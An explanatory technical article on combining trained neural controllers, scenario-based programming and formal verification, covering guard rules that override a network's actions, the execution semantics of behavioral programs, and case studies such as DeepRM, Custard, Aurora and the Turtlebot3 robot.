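# Combining Deep Learning, Formal Verification and Scenario-Based Programming for Safety-Critical Autonomous Controllers

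## Why combine trained networks, scenarios and formal verification?

Researchers combine deep learning, formal verification and scenario-based programming to build controllers for drones, cars and robots, where an error can injure people or destroy equipment. A trained neural network chooses the actions. Scenarios, small executable rules that each describe one thing the system should do or must not do, constrain those choices. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check whether the network, the rules or both satisfy a stated property. Much of the work comes from connected research groups in Israel, around Guy Katz at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Achiya Elyasaf at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and David Harel at the Weizmann Institute of Science.

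In scenario-based programming, also called scenario-based modelling or behavioral programming, a scenario is one rule in a program. Engineers who test self-driving cars use the word differently, to mean a traffic situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

### The learned controller

A neural network is a numerical function built from layers of units called neurons. In a controller, each neuron in the input layer holds one reading, such as speed or the distance to an obstacle. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the values before it by fixed weights, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −3 that receives 1 and 1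 computes −1, so it passes on 0. The values move forward layer by layer to the output layer, which has one neuron for each possible action, and the controller takes the action whose neuron has the highest value.

Katz's running example is a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons (those between input and output) and two actions. Inputs of 1 and 0 produce the scores 1 and 0, so the network selects the first action; inputs of 0 and 1 produce 0 and 3, so it selects the second. Anyone can check a network this small by hand. Networks in practical use are far larger, and an automated training procedure sets their weights. Researchers call them opaque because no programmer can point to the weight that accounts for a particular choice. But these networks score every action, which makes them easier to correct from outside. If a rule forbids the highest-scoring action, the next highest is available.

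Vehicles also use networks for perception. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* describes a system in which a network estimates the system's state from camera images and the controller is a separate component. The scenario work concentrates on networks that select actions.

Engineers can train such a network by deep reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard cycle. At time step *t* the learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings and selects an action. The surroundings move to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's mapping from states to actions is its policy, and the network implements that mapping. Training adjusts the weights to raise the return, which is the sum of future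 rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here *R* is the reward at a given step and γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward counts for about 35 per cent as much as one of the same size ten steps earlier. The designers have to convey everything they want from the vehicle to the network through this one sum.

### Why good average performance is weak evidence

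Rare events are hard to see in an average. Suppose a vehicle earns a reward of 1 for each uneventful trip, loses 100 for a collision, and collides once in 10,000 trips. Its average reward is about 0.99, compared with 1 for a vehicle that never collides, a difference few people would notice on a training curve. A test of 1,000 independent trips would include no collisions about 90% of the time.

Katz gives a real example from a less dangerous field: DeepRM, a system in which a network assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. It performs very well compared with hand-written software for the same task, but its developers found that the network's output sometimes assigned resources to a job that did not exist. They added code that changes the choice to "pass" whenever this happens. Other researchers later found further undesirable behaviour in it. In a data centre such an error wastes some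 time, but a network steering a vehicle could make errors just as odd and rare.

Tests may also differ from real-world conditions. Yerushalmi and colleagues note that engineers may deploy an agent on a different distribution of inputs from the one they trained it on. Networks can also be sensitive to tiny changes in their inputs. Researchers have fooled image classifiers that did very well on ordinary tests by slightly altering the pictures. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) cite an old maxim of software engineering, that testing can show the presence of faults but never their absence.

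Whether a controller's behavior is a fault depends on the property it must satisfy. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a drone entering the airspace around a runway. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drone landing. A recording of one flight can refute the safety property, but no finite recording can refute the liveness property, because the drone might still land after the recording stops. A specification usually needs both, since a drone that never takes off satisfies the safety property without doing anything useful. Katz's examples of liveness are a resource allocator that eventually schedules every waiting job, and an internet traffic controller that must not stay at a low sending rate forever without trying a higher one.

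### What rules and proofs each contribute

Scenarios contribute rules that people can read. A modeller writes each rule as a separate small program that requests some events and blocks others, and a common execution mechanism combines them. If engineers discover a fault after deployment, they can add a rule without changing the network. Katz objects that DeepRM's developers put their corrections into ordinary Python code around the network. As corrections accumulate, it becomes unclear which one prevails when several apply, and part of the system's logic ends up where other developers would not look for it. Scenarios remove the ambiguity because they interact in a defined way. Their form makes it plausible that they are also easier to understand, but Katz evaluated them by writing rules for two systems and did not measure how well other engineers read them.

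Rules alone would make a poor controller. Harel, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2023), in *Categorizing methods for integrating machine learning with executable specifications*, note that expert knowledge is costly to obtain, that translating it from natural language into executable form is error-prone, and that some learned systems have beaten algorithms carefully designed by experts. A rule about pedestrians also requires a component that can recognise a pedestrian in an image, and that component will probably be a network. Katz does not think a growing body of rules might eventually make the network redundant. These rules mostly forbid actions, and the system still needs the network to rank the ones that remain.

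Verification can check a network's behaviour on every input in a stated range, which testing cannot do when there are infinitely many. An engineer gives the verifier the network, limits on its inputs and a property. The verifier then searches within those limits for an input that makes the network violate the property, and returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. For example, an engineer could check whether any set of readings with an obstacle less than half a metre ahead leads the network to choose "forward".

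Relying on proof alone is difficult, partly because of scale. Katz described the available methods in 2020 as having limited scalability, and Yerushalmi and colleagues said the same two years later. An engineer who learns from a counterexample exactly where a network fails may also have no good way to change it there. And someone has to write a property formally before a verifier can check it. The three techniques therefore complement each other. Scenarios supply properties and repairs, verification can check both the network and how the scenario rules interact, and the network handles the large part of the task that nobody knows how to write as rules.

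### The 2021 proposal

*Towards combining deep learning, verification, and scenario-based programming* (Katz and Elyasaf, 2021) is a three-page paper on combining the three techniques, presented on 18 May 2021 at the first International Workshop on Verification of Autonomous and Robotic Systems, held online. Katz and Elyasaf begin by observing that trained networks often outperform algorithms hand-crafted by experts, and that engineers increasingly use these networks in safety-critical systems, including as controllers for autonomous vehicles and drones. Yerushalmi, Katz, Elyasaf and colleagues later cited the paper as work on guarding an agent after training, and contrasted it with their own attempt to change what the agent learns.

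The two also led a research project on road vehicles in 2020 and 2021. In *Guiding and Guarding Deep Learning for Autonomous Vehicles using Scenario-Based Programming*, Katz and Elyasaf (2023) describe its long-term goal as integrating deep learning with software engineering to make transport systems safer and more robust. This goal is broader than patching individual networks. It would make the rules part of the product, and engineers would revise them along with the network over the product's lifetime.

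### Where scenarios can enter

Scenarios can act on a learned controller while it runs or while it trains, and they can also supply the property that a verifier checks.

At run time, the scenarios run alongside the trained network. When the highest-scoring action would break a rule, a guard scenario blocks it and the system takes the best-scoring action that is still allowed. Engineers can add or change a rule without retraining, which Yerushalmi and colleagues explain takes too much time and computation to repeat whenever requirements change. However, the network itself is unchanged and can still give a forbidden action the highest score, so the vehicle relies on the guard at every step. Carelessly written rules can also combine to block every action, which stops the program.

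Yerushalmi and colleagues lower the agent's reward during training when it takes an action that a scenario forbids. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) instead keep violations out of the reward, count them separately for each scenario and limit each count. Both methods build the rule's influence into the network's weights, so the finished network can run without a guard. But training only makes the agent more likely to obey the rule, which is all that Yerushalmi and colleagues claim for theirs. A designer who needs a guarantee has to get it another way.

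The remaining possibility is to translate a scenario into a verification query, which checks whether any permitted input makes the network choose an action that the scenario forbids. If none does, a guard for that rule may be unnecessary. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineers know of at least one situation that calls for a guard or more training. The result applies to one fixed set of weights, so they have to repeat the check each time they retrain.

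Harel and colleagues place these uses in a wider classification of ways to combine machine learning with executable specifications, which include procedural code, rule systems and temporal logic as well as scenarios. They describe each approach by its core technology, the role of the specification, the role of the learned part, the phase in which the two are combined and the technique used to combine them. Run-time guards fall under enforcing behaviour during inference, when a trained network computes its outputs. Penalties on the reward count as reward shaping, while costs kept separate from the reward count as a way of ensuring safety. They list verification under training rather than as its own phase, because in the work they cite, engineers check the network against a specification and repair it during training if it fails. There is a good case for treating verification separately, since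 a verifier can also check a network that nobody intends to retrain. Harel and colleagues say that the boundaries between their categories are not formal.

They also advise on how to choose between the options. For a single new rule in a finished system, such as a changed road sign that a driver-assistance system must handle, they suggest a run-time override. When there are several rules and it is unclear how to rank them against each other and against the network's recommendations, they expect engineers to build the rules into training. The advice is sensible, but it rests on their design experience because the article is a review and includes no experiment comparing the options on the same task.

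### Developments from 2019 to 2026

In *Labor Division with Movable Walls* (2019), Harel, Marron, Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed building intelligent systems from learned and hand-specified components and moving the boundary between them during development. For instance, engineers might replace a learned part with explicit rules once they understand its task better. The same year, Elyasaf and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a player in a simplified game of robot football by tuning the scenario-based rules that made up its main program.

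Katz reversed this arrangement in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-based Modeling*, which he presented at a conference in February 2020. The network was the main component, and scenarios could overrule it. His workshop paper with Elyasaf followed in May 2021, and that October Amir and colleagues presented their work on verifying networks trained by reinforcement learning. Yerushalmi and colleagues added scenarios to the reward in February 2022, and that June Corsi and colleagues moved them into separate costs, for robots. The classification by Harel and colleagues appeared online in October 2023.

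Later work has gone in several directions. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws on the papers about training with scenarios and combines verification with a shield, a run-time component that corrects a controller's unsafe actions. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines combining deep reinforcement learning with BPpy, a tool for writing scenarios in Python. *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (2025) combines scenario-based programming with large language models. Research on verifying networks that control vehicles has also continued separately. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) is a case study from flight, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) deals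 with the harder case of a network that acts on camera images, where each action changes what the camera records next.

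## How does a scenario-based program describe and produce behaviour?

Scenario-based programming grew out of message sequence charts, diagrams with a vertical line for each object in a system and arrows for the messages between them, with time running down the page. Engineers draw these charts early in a project to record typical exchanges. Damm and Harel (2001), in *LSCs*, objected that the notation didn't specify whether a chart showed everything the system might do or only a sample.

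Damm and Harel's live sequence charts, which they first proposed in 1998, let the engineer choose between two kinds of chart. An existential chart describes behaviour that must occur in at least one run of the system. A universal chart applies to every run. Whenever its starting condition occurs, the rest of the chart must follow. In their example of an automated rail-car, a universal chart starts when a car receives a destination. The car must then request departure, receive an acknowledgement, start its engine and engage it, in that order. Within a chart, "hot" elements must happen and "cold" ones may, and engineers can use hot elements to describe sequences that must never occur. If no car ever receives a destination, the system satisfies the universal chart without doing anything, so Damm and Harel recommended that tools check whether at least one run reaches the starting condition.

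Harel and Marelly (2003) turned the charts into programs with a tool called the Play-Engine. A developer acts out a scenario on a mock-up of the system's user interface, and the tool executes the resulting charts directly. They argued that this is closer to how people think. Someone explaining a cash machine says what happens after they insert a card and type a PIN, rather than listing the controller's internal modes. Harel and Marelly called the Play-Engine a research-level tool and left open what kinds of system it would suit.

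Harel, Marron and Weiss then defined the underlying idea without the diagrams and implemented it in BPJ, a Java library. Each scenario became a piece of ordinary code, which they called a behaviour thread or b-thread, and the method became known as behavioral programming.

### One step of execution

A scenario runs until it reaches a synchronisation point, where it pauses and declares three sets of events. It requests events that it proposes should happen next, waits for events that it does not propose but must respond to, and blocks events that it forbids for now. When every scenario has paused, the execution mechanism selects one enabled event, meaning one that at least one scenario requests and none blocks. It then resumes every scenario that requested or waited for that event, and these run to their next synchronisation points. The other scenarios stay paused, and their declarations still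 apply in the next round.

Several events may be enabled at once, and the scenarios need not specify which comes first. Depending on the tool, the mechanism chooses at random, follows a priority order, looks ahead to avoid bad outcomes, or uses a learned strategy. If scenarios block every requested event, the program is in deadlock.

A scenario can block an event without referring to the scenarios that request it, so a programmer can add a rule without editing or even reading the existing ones.

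### The water tank

Katz illustrates the cycle with a tank that has a hot tap and a cold tap. The scenario AddHotWater waits for the event WaterLow and then requests AddHot three times. AddColdWater does the same with AddCold. With only these two scenarios, the six additions can come in any of 20 orders, including some with three hot additions in a row. To keep the temperature steady, the modeller adds a third scenario, Stability, which waits for AddHot while blocking AddCold, then waits for AddCold while blocking AddHot, and repeats. If a sensor requests WaterLow once, the program then has only one possible run, whose event log is shown in the last column.

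| Step | Requested | Blocked | Selected event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WaterLow | AddCold | WaterLow |
| 2 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |
| 3 | AddHot, AddCold | AddHot | AddCold |
| 4 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |
| 5 | AddHot, AddCold | AddHot | AddCold |
| 6 | AddHot, AddCold | AddCold | AddHot |
| 7 | AddCold | AddHot | AddCold |

The two original scenarios have not changed. Stability requests nothing, so on its own it would never add any water.

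The version in *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a weaker third scenario, which only prevents two hot additions in a row by blocking another after each one until some other event occurs. This permits four orders of all six additions, but the program can also deadlock. If the three cold additions come first, one hot addition can follow, but then the third scenario blocks the next one and no scenario is left to request cold water. The program stops with two hot additions outstanding. Four of its eight possible runs end early in this way, although each of the three scenarios looks correct on its own.

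### The formal definition

Katz defines a scenario as a small state machine over a set of events *E* that all the scenarios share:

$$O = \langle Q, \delta, q_0, R, B \rangle$$

*Q* is the set of states, one for each synchronisation point, and *q*₀ is the initial state. The maps *R* and *B* give the events that the scenario requests and blocks in each state. The transition function δ gives the next state after an event. Waited-for events need no separate map because δ specifies how they can change the scenario's state. Events that do not concern the scenario leave its state unchanged.

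A program made of *n* scenarios is also a state machine. Its state is the list *q* = ⟨*q*₁, …, *qₙ*⟩ of the states of its scenarios. Ashrov and Katz (2023), in *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules*, write the set of enabled events as

$$E(q) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} R_i(q_i) \setminus \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} B_i(q_i)$$

In step 2 of the water tank, the scenarios request AddHot and AddCold but block AddCold, so the mechanism can select only AddHot. After the mechanism selects an event *e*, each scenario moves according to its own transition function, so the new state is ⟨δ₁(*q*₁, *e*), …, δₙ(*qₙ*, *e*)⟩. A run is the sequence of events that the mechanism selects, starting from the initial state.

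Because the formula subtracts the blocks last, one block overrides any number of requests. A new scenario that only blocks events can therefore remove runs or cut them short, but it cannot produce a sequence that the old scenarios did not permit. If the old program satisfied a safety property about the order of events, the new one still does. Liveness properties may no longer hold, because the new scenario may block an event that another requirement depends on.

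### Events that carry numbers

Named events are enough for taps, but a speed or a sensor reading can take too many values to list. Katz describes an extension in which an event is a variable and scenarios state conditions on it. One scenario might request an integer *e* ≥ 5 while another blocks *e* ≥ 7. The values 5 and 6 remain, and the mechanism could select 6. In general, if the requests are *r*₁ to *rₘ* and the blocks are *b*₁ to *bₖ*, it needs a value that satisfies

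$$(r_1 \lor \dots \lor r_m) \land \neg (b_1 \lor \dots \lor b_k)$$

A scenario-based program can use a constraint solver to find values that meet a set of conditions. The Python tool BPpy uses a solver called Z3.

The solver can also save a lot of computation. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares programs that use it with equivalent programs that list every value as a separate event. In one test game, a player pours water into a ring of buckets and an opponent empties neighbouring ones. As the buckets grew, time and memory rose exponentially for the program that listed its events and stayed constant for the one with the solver. The solver did less well at finding a point inside a circle but outside a polygon drawn within it. Listing the values took about as long, or less, until the polygon had 164 sides. The researchers suspect that the many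 equations over real numbers slowed the solver down. That is a concern for vehicles, whose sensors and controls also produce real numbers.

### Checking a program and repairing it

A model checker explores the states a system can reach. For a safety property it searches for a bad state, and for a liveness property it searches for a cycle in which the good event never comes. Scenarios influence one another only through events at synchronisation points, so the checker can treat all the code between two such points as one step instead of considering every way that lines from different scenarios might interleave. Katz and Harel, in *Concurrency Idioms and their Effect on Program Analysis*, present this as a trade-off in which programmers accept limits on how parallel parts interact and get a program that is easier to analyse. The benefit depends on programmers keeping to those limits, because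 scenarios in Python or Java could also exchange data through shared variables, which the analysis would miss.

The number of combined states can still be a problem. In the water tank, the two scenarios that add water have four states each and Stability has two, which makes 32 combinations, of which the program reaches only seven. Larger programs can reach hundreds of thousands of states. An explicit checker visits these states one at a time. BPpy has a symbolic checker, which represents whole sets of states with compact formulas or diagrams. This checker explores each scenario separately, translates it into a module for an existing model checker, and adds a main module that selects events.

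*Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares this checker with the explicit one in BPjs, a tool for writing scenarios in JavaScript. In the table, "dining philosophers" is a standard puzzle about diners who share forks. The times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| Program | Events | States | BPpy, symbolic | BPjs, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
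| Hot and cold water, 90 portions, two cold scenarios | 3 | 8,462 | 5.3 | 215.6 |
| Hot and cold water, 90 portions, three cold scenarios | 4 | 519,151 | 7.4 | over 3,600 |
| Dining philosophers, six diners | 36 | 30,862 | over 3,600 | 56.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21 | 69,502 | over 3,600 | 1,852.1 |

The symbolic checker performed well with many states but poorly with many different events. A bounded version, which looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps, checked tic-tac-toe in 26.1 seconds. All the programs satisfied their properties, so the comparison measures how long a complete search takes, not how quickly each tool would find a fault.

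When a checker finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led to it. Engineers can then repair the program by adding a scenario that follows this sequence and blocks its last event. The existing scenarios stay as they are, but the engineers have to check the program again in case the new block causes a deadlock. Katz and Harel single out blocking as a feature that makes programs easier to repair, and Ashrov and Katz point to tools that make repairs automatically.

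### Making sure that something eventually happens

Repair by blocking works less well when the fault is that something never happens. *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive* (Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss, 2024) gives an example from a railway crossing. One scenario requests three freight trains, a second requests three maintenance trains, and a third keeps requesting passenger trains. A rule is later added that a maintenance train must come between any two freight trains, so a new scenario blocks the next freight train until a maintenance train approaches. If all three maintenance trains come first, only one freight train can follow. Passenger trains continue forever, so there is no deadlock, and the program obeys every block. It still fails the requirement for at least three freight trains, because a request proposes an event but does not guarantee it.

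They first tried to repair the program with a model checker, which found a run in which an endless series of passenger trains kept the remaining freight trains out. They added a scenario requiring another type of train between passenger trains in the early rounds, but this did not fix the original fault and caused a deadlock once the other trains had finished. Their next scenario made the three types take turns for three rounds. The program then met every requirement, but it excluded many timetables that broke no rule.

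They instead let a scenario mark a state as "must-finish". They add a function *L* to the formal definition, with *L*(*q*) = 1 if the state *q* is marked and 0 otherwise. A run is live if no scenario stays in a must-finish state forever, meaning that for every scenario *i* and every time *t*, there is a later time *t*′ at which *Lᵢ* is 0. The researchers tested the idea on a published collection of 55 common specification patterns, 18 of which involve liveness, and could express all of them in short scenarios.

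The execution mechanism then has to avoid choices that make a live run impossible. One method converts the program into a Büchi automaton, a state machine in which an acceptable run must visit certain states infinitely often. The mechanism works out from which states this is still possible and never leaves them. The other method assigns a reward of −1 for entering a must-finish state and +1 for leaving it. At each step it permits an event *e* in state *s* only if

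$$\sum_{t'=0}^{t-1} R_{t'} + Q^*(s, e) > -1$$

Here *R* is the reward at each earlier step and *Q*\* is the best discounted future reward available after choosing *e*. If a program that starts outside any must-finish state enters one and cannot get out, its total is −1, so the condition rules that choice out. If it can get out later, the discounted +1 lifts the total above −1. Yaacov and colleagues prove that every live run meets this condition and that a run selected this way is live with probability 1.

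Both methods explore the whole state space in advance, which soon becomes impractical, so the researchers also trained a neural network to choose the events. On an enlarged version of part of the crossing program, with an estimated 11.5 billion states, the network found a valid timetable in a median of nine seconds. The result is weaker than this speed suggests, because the network produced only one acceptable timetable, whereas the exact method preserves all of them. The proof also does not cover the network, since it assumes exact values of *Q*\*. In addition, the state count was large mainly because the counters ran higher, and the number of variables given to the network barely changed.

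### The tools

Programmers can write scenarios in several general-purpose languages, including C++ with the BPC framework and JavaScript with BPjs. In early 2025, BPpy's developers still regarded BPjs as the best available tool for verifying scenario-based programs. In *Scaling-Up Behavioral Programming*, Harel and Katz applied scenario-based programming to a web server and found that a program of this size needed extensions, including a way to express time limits. ScenarioTools is a suite for modelling and analysing systems that respond continually to their surroundings.

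BPpy has the closest connection to machine learning because most libraries for training networks are also in Python. It has a solver and a symbolic checker, and the 2025 version also lets a scenario choose between outcomes with stated probabilities. BPpy can translate the program for PRISM and Storm, which compute the exact probability of an event instead of estimating it from repeated runs. The calculation was fast for small programs, but in a version of the Monty Hall game-show puzzle with ten doors, translation alone took more than two hours when the host opened six of them.

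BPpy can also present a scenario program as a training environment for reinforcement learning, so a network learns which enabled event to select. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests this on a program that mixes pancake batter from wet and dry portions. The program can add blueberries only once three-quarters of the batter is in, and only while the batter is thin, so a poor mixing order can prevent it from ever adding them. With a reward for adding the blueberries, the network found a valid order in 15 to 20 seconds at every size tested. An exhaustive search took between 123 and 927 seconds, though it used less than a tenth of the memory. The developers left for future work a study of how easily other programmers could use the combined tools.

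## How can scenarios override a trained network while it runs?

An override rule sets out when a controller should disregard its network and what it should do instead. Katz defines such a rule as a triple:

$$\langle P, Q, \alpha \rangle$$

Each override rule has a condition *P* on the network's inputs, a condition *Q* on its outputs, and a replacement action α. When the network receives inputs *x* and computes scores *N*(*x*), the controller takes α if *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*N*(*x*)) are both true. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring action as usual. To make a rule depend only on the inputs, regardless of the network's scores, the designer sets *Q* to "true".

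The correction DeepRM's developers wrote by hand fits this form. DeepRM keeps waiting jobs in numbered slots, and each output either starts the job in one slot or passes. For slot 3, *P* is "slot 3 is empty", *Q* is "the network's highest score is for slot 3", and α is "pass".

Many safety rules forbid an action without specifying a replacement. For example, "Do not drive forward when something is in the way" leaves open whether the robot should turn or stop. Other rules require a specific action. Guard scenarios can enforce both kinds by blocking actions. To forbid an action, a guard blocks it and leaves the choice among the others to the network's ranking. To force an action α, it blocks every action except α.

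### The network as a scenario

Katz represents the network as a separate scenario in the program. The program has events for the possible inputs and an event for each output, and each decision takes two rounds of the execution cycle.

In the first round, a sensor scenario requests the input event for the current readings. The network's scenario and the guards have been waiting for an input event, so they resume. In the next round, the network's scenario requests every output event. Each guard checks whether its condition *P* holds for the readings and, if so, blocks the outputs its rule forbids. The execution mechanism then selects the highest-scoring output that no guard has blocked. Other parts of the program, such as the code that drives the motors, respond to that event, and the network's scenario goes back to waiting for an input.

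If *B*(*x*) is the set of outputs that the guards block for the inputs *x*, the controller's action is

$$a(x) = \arg\max_{i \notin B(x)} N_i(x)$$

The guards always act in time because the mechanism does not select an event until every resumed scenario has reached its next synchronisation point. The order in which the engineers wrote the guards does not matter.

The network's scenario requests every output the network could produce, and the scores determine which one is selected. Because the rules don't depend on the network's weights, engineers can replace the network with a retrained one without editing any guard, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their meaning. A model checker can also ignore the scores and treat every requested output as possible. If the program satisfies a property under that assumption, it satisfies it with any network that has the same outputs, although the checker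 may also report faults that the actual network would never cause.

For many rules, a guard doesn't need *Q*. If the robot must not choose FORWARD when an obstacle is close, the guard can block FORWARD in that situation regardless of the network's output. The block has no effect if the output is LEFT. The guard needs *Q* when the replacement depends on the network's output.

### A constructed example with two distances

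The following robot is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. Its network has two inputs, the distance *d* to whatever is in front and the clearance *l* on the left, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has two actions, with these scores:

$$\text{FORWARD} = \text{ReLU}(2d - l), \qquad \text{LEFT} = \text{ReLU}(l - d) + 0.1$$

The robot is in a corner, with an obstacle close ahead (*d* = 0.2) and a wall touching its left side (*l* = 0). The network scores FORWARD at 0.4 and LEFT at 0.1, so it drives the robot towards the obstacle.

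An engineer adds a guard, FrontGuard, that blocks FORWARD when *d* ≤ 0.2. The best remaining action is LEFT, and the robot turns into the wall. The engineer then adds LeftGuard, which blocks LEFT when *l* ≤ 0.2. Now the guards block both actions and the program deadlocks. Katz similarly warns that two guards that are each reasonable can leave the network with no permitted output. A real robot's behavior at this point depends on its hardware. If the motors keep following the last command, the robot could keep moving after the deadlock.

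The usual remedy is an action that no guard may block. Here the engineer adds STOP, with a constant score of 0.

| Guards in the program | Blocked | Actions left, with scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | FORWARD 0.4, LEFT 0.1 | Drives at the obstacle |
| FrontGuard | FORWARD | LEFT 0.1 | Turns into the wall |
| FrontGuard, LeftGuard | FORWARD, LEFT | None | Deadlock |
| FrontGuard, LeftGuard, with STOP available | FORWARD, LEFT | STOP 0 | Stops |

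The robot stops only when both guards are active. LEFT always scores at least 0.1, so it beats STOP whenever it is allowed. If LeftGuard blocks LEFT but FORWARD is allowed, then *l* is at most 0.2 and *d* is above 0.2, so FORWARD scores above 0.2 and also beats STOP.

FrontGuard on its own causes trouble beyond this one corner. If every pair of readings is equally likely, the network chooses FORWARD with an obstacle at 0.2 or closer on 2% of inputs, and in about 96% of those cases the left clearance is also 0.2 or less. At such short range, this network prefers FORWARD only when there is little room on the left. FrontGuard therefore switches to the network's second choice in just the situations where that choice is bad. The percentages are specific to this invented network, but a real network could have the same problem, since it may have learned to rank an action second because that action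 is dangerous. An engineer who adds a guard should check what the network does instead, as well as whether the guard removes the original fault.

STOP can leave the robot stuck forever. If nothing around the robot moves, the next readings are again 0.2 and 0, the guards block the same actions, and the robot stops again. The safety properties hold, but the robot never reaches its destination. Yaacov and colleagues use the requirement that a robot must eventually reach its target as an example of what ordinary scenarios cannot directly express or enforce.

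The must-finish marking would help only partly. A scenario could mark every state before arrival as must-finish, so that halting forever counts as a failure. The execution mechanism would then have to find actions that lead out of the corner, which requires predicting the result of each action. In the railway program, events follow from the scenarios, but a robot's next reading comes from the world, so the engineers would also have to supply a model of how *d* and *l* change when the robot moves.

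A different choice would not help here, because STOP is the only permitted action. The designers have to give the robot another way out, such as reversing. A guard on reversing would need a sensor at the back, and if that guard can also block reversing, the robot still needs STOP. Proving that a set of guards never deadlocks is a task for verification.

### DeepRM and Custard

Katz applied the construction to two existing systems. For DeepRM, the guard waits for an input event, finds the empty job slots, and blocks the outputs that would assign resources to them. It never blocks "pass", so it cannot cause a deadlock.

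This guard behaves differently from a hand-written rule that turns every invalid choice into "pass". Suppose the network scores the empty slot 3 at 0.5, a real job in slot 1 at 0.3 and "pass" at 0.2. The rule makes the system pass, leaving the resources idle for that step, while the guard blocks slot 3 and the system starts the job in slot 1. That looks like an improvement, provided the network's second choice is sensible. Some training methods teach a network to estimate the return from every action, so the second-highest score is also an estimate of that action's return. Others mainly teach it to rank the best action first, so there is less reason to trust the order of the remaining actions.

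The other system is Custard, a learned congestion controller, which sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Such a controller should occasionally try a higher rate, because otherwise it may never detect that more capacity has become available. This is a liveness requirement, so blocking cannot enforce it directly. Katz's guard instead forces a change after 10 rounds with the same choice.

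The limit turns "eventually" into a safety property, since 11 identical rounds in a row are a breach that anyone can see in a log. The guard needs a memory, which a scenario has in its state. It could store the last choice *r* and the number of consecutive rounds *c* in which *r* has occurred, and block according to

$$B(r, c) = \begin{cases} \{r\} & \text{if } c = 10 \\ \varnothing & \text{if } c < 10 \end{cases}$$

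Any different choice resets the count to 1. Yerushalmi and colleagues later used a similar counter during training to discourage repeated increases in sending rate.

The bounded rule is easier to enforce than the original requirement, but the two aren't equivalent. The rule only requires a change of rate, so a controller could satisfy it by alternating between two low rates and never trying a high one. To prevent this, the designer would have to count rounds since the last increase and then block everything except an increase. The number 10 is also a design decision. A smaller number makes the controller explore more often and could disturb a connection already running at the right speed.

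The same kind of counter would not free the robot in the corner, because blocking STOP after 10 rounds would remove the only action the robot is permitted and bring back the deadlock. Custard can change its choice because it has other rates available.

Katz presents the guards' code for both systems but gives no measurements of the guarded systems. The cases show that short scenarios can express the rules, but not whether DeepRM finishes jobs sooner with the guard, or how much data Custard gains or loses through its forced changes.

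*Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules* (Katz, 2021) added another case study and extended the method to recurrent networks. A recurrent network keeps a memory from one decision to the next, so the same readings can produce different scores at different times. A guard that depends only on the readings works as before, because it removes an action regardless of its score. The guarded system is harder to test, however, because which action replaces a blocked one also depends on earlier readings.

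### Aurora and Turtlebot3

In 2023, Ashrov and Katz tried override scenarios on two larger systems: Aurora, another learned congestion controller, and the Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot common in research and teaching. Katz and other colleagues had already used both in studies that applied scenarios during training.

Ashrov and Katz used scenarios to add a feature to Aurora: a scavenger mode, in which a connection gives way to other traffic and uses the leftover capacity. This suits a large background download that should not slow down someone's video call. A controller trained to use a connection well may not give way without such a mode. The scenarios override the network's choice of rate without changing the network, so nobody has to train a second controller for low-priority traffic.

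Guards that rely on ranking are also hard to apply to Aurora. DeepRM's network scores a short list of actions, so the program can fall back on the second-best one. Aurora's network outputs only a single number, the change in sending rate. If a rule rejects that number, something other than the network has to supply a new one.

The Turtlebot3 is closer to the two-distance example. Its network uses distance readings to steer the robot to a target without a map. Ashrov and Katz wrote a guard that uses a distance threshold of 0.22 to prevent collisions, and another scenario, ConservativeAction, that makes the robot behave more cautiously. They tested the rules on agents trained with the method of Corsi and colleagues. The agents' success rates ranged from 4% to 96%, and each agent was run from 100 starting positions.

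The wide range of agents is a strength of this design. An agent that succeeds 4% of the time can hardly navigate, and a collision guard won't enable it to reach the target. An agent that succeeds 96% of the time has only about four failures in 100 runs for a guard to prevent. A rule has more room to help or harm the agents in between. The success rate doesn't distinguish between hitting something and never arriving, so if a guard turns collisions into endless waiting, the robot is safer but its success rate stays the same.

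Ashrov and Katz plot the results for individual agents and regard the two case studies as showing that the approach is feasible. They also make the much stronger claim that such rules are powerful enough to ensure a network's safety. With 100 runs, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points either way, so a modest difference between an agent with guards and the same agent without them could be chance. Even an agent that completed all 100 runs without a collision could have a true collision rate of up to about 3%, which is tolerable for a small laboratory robot but far too high for a car.

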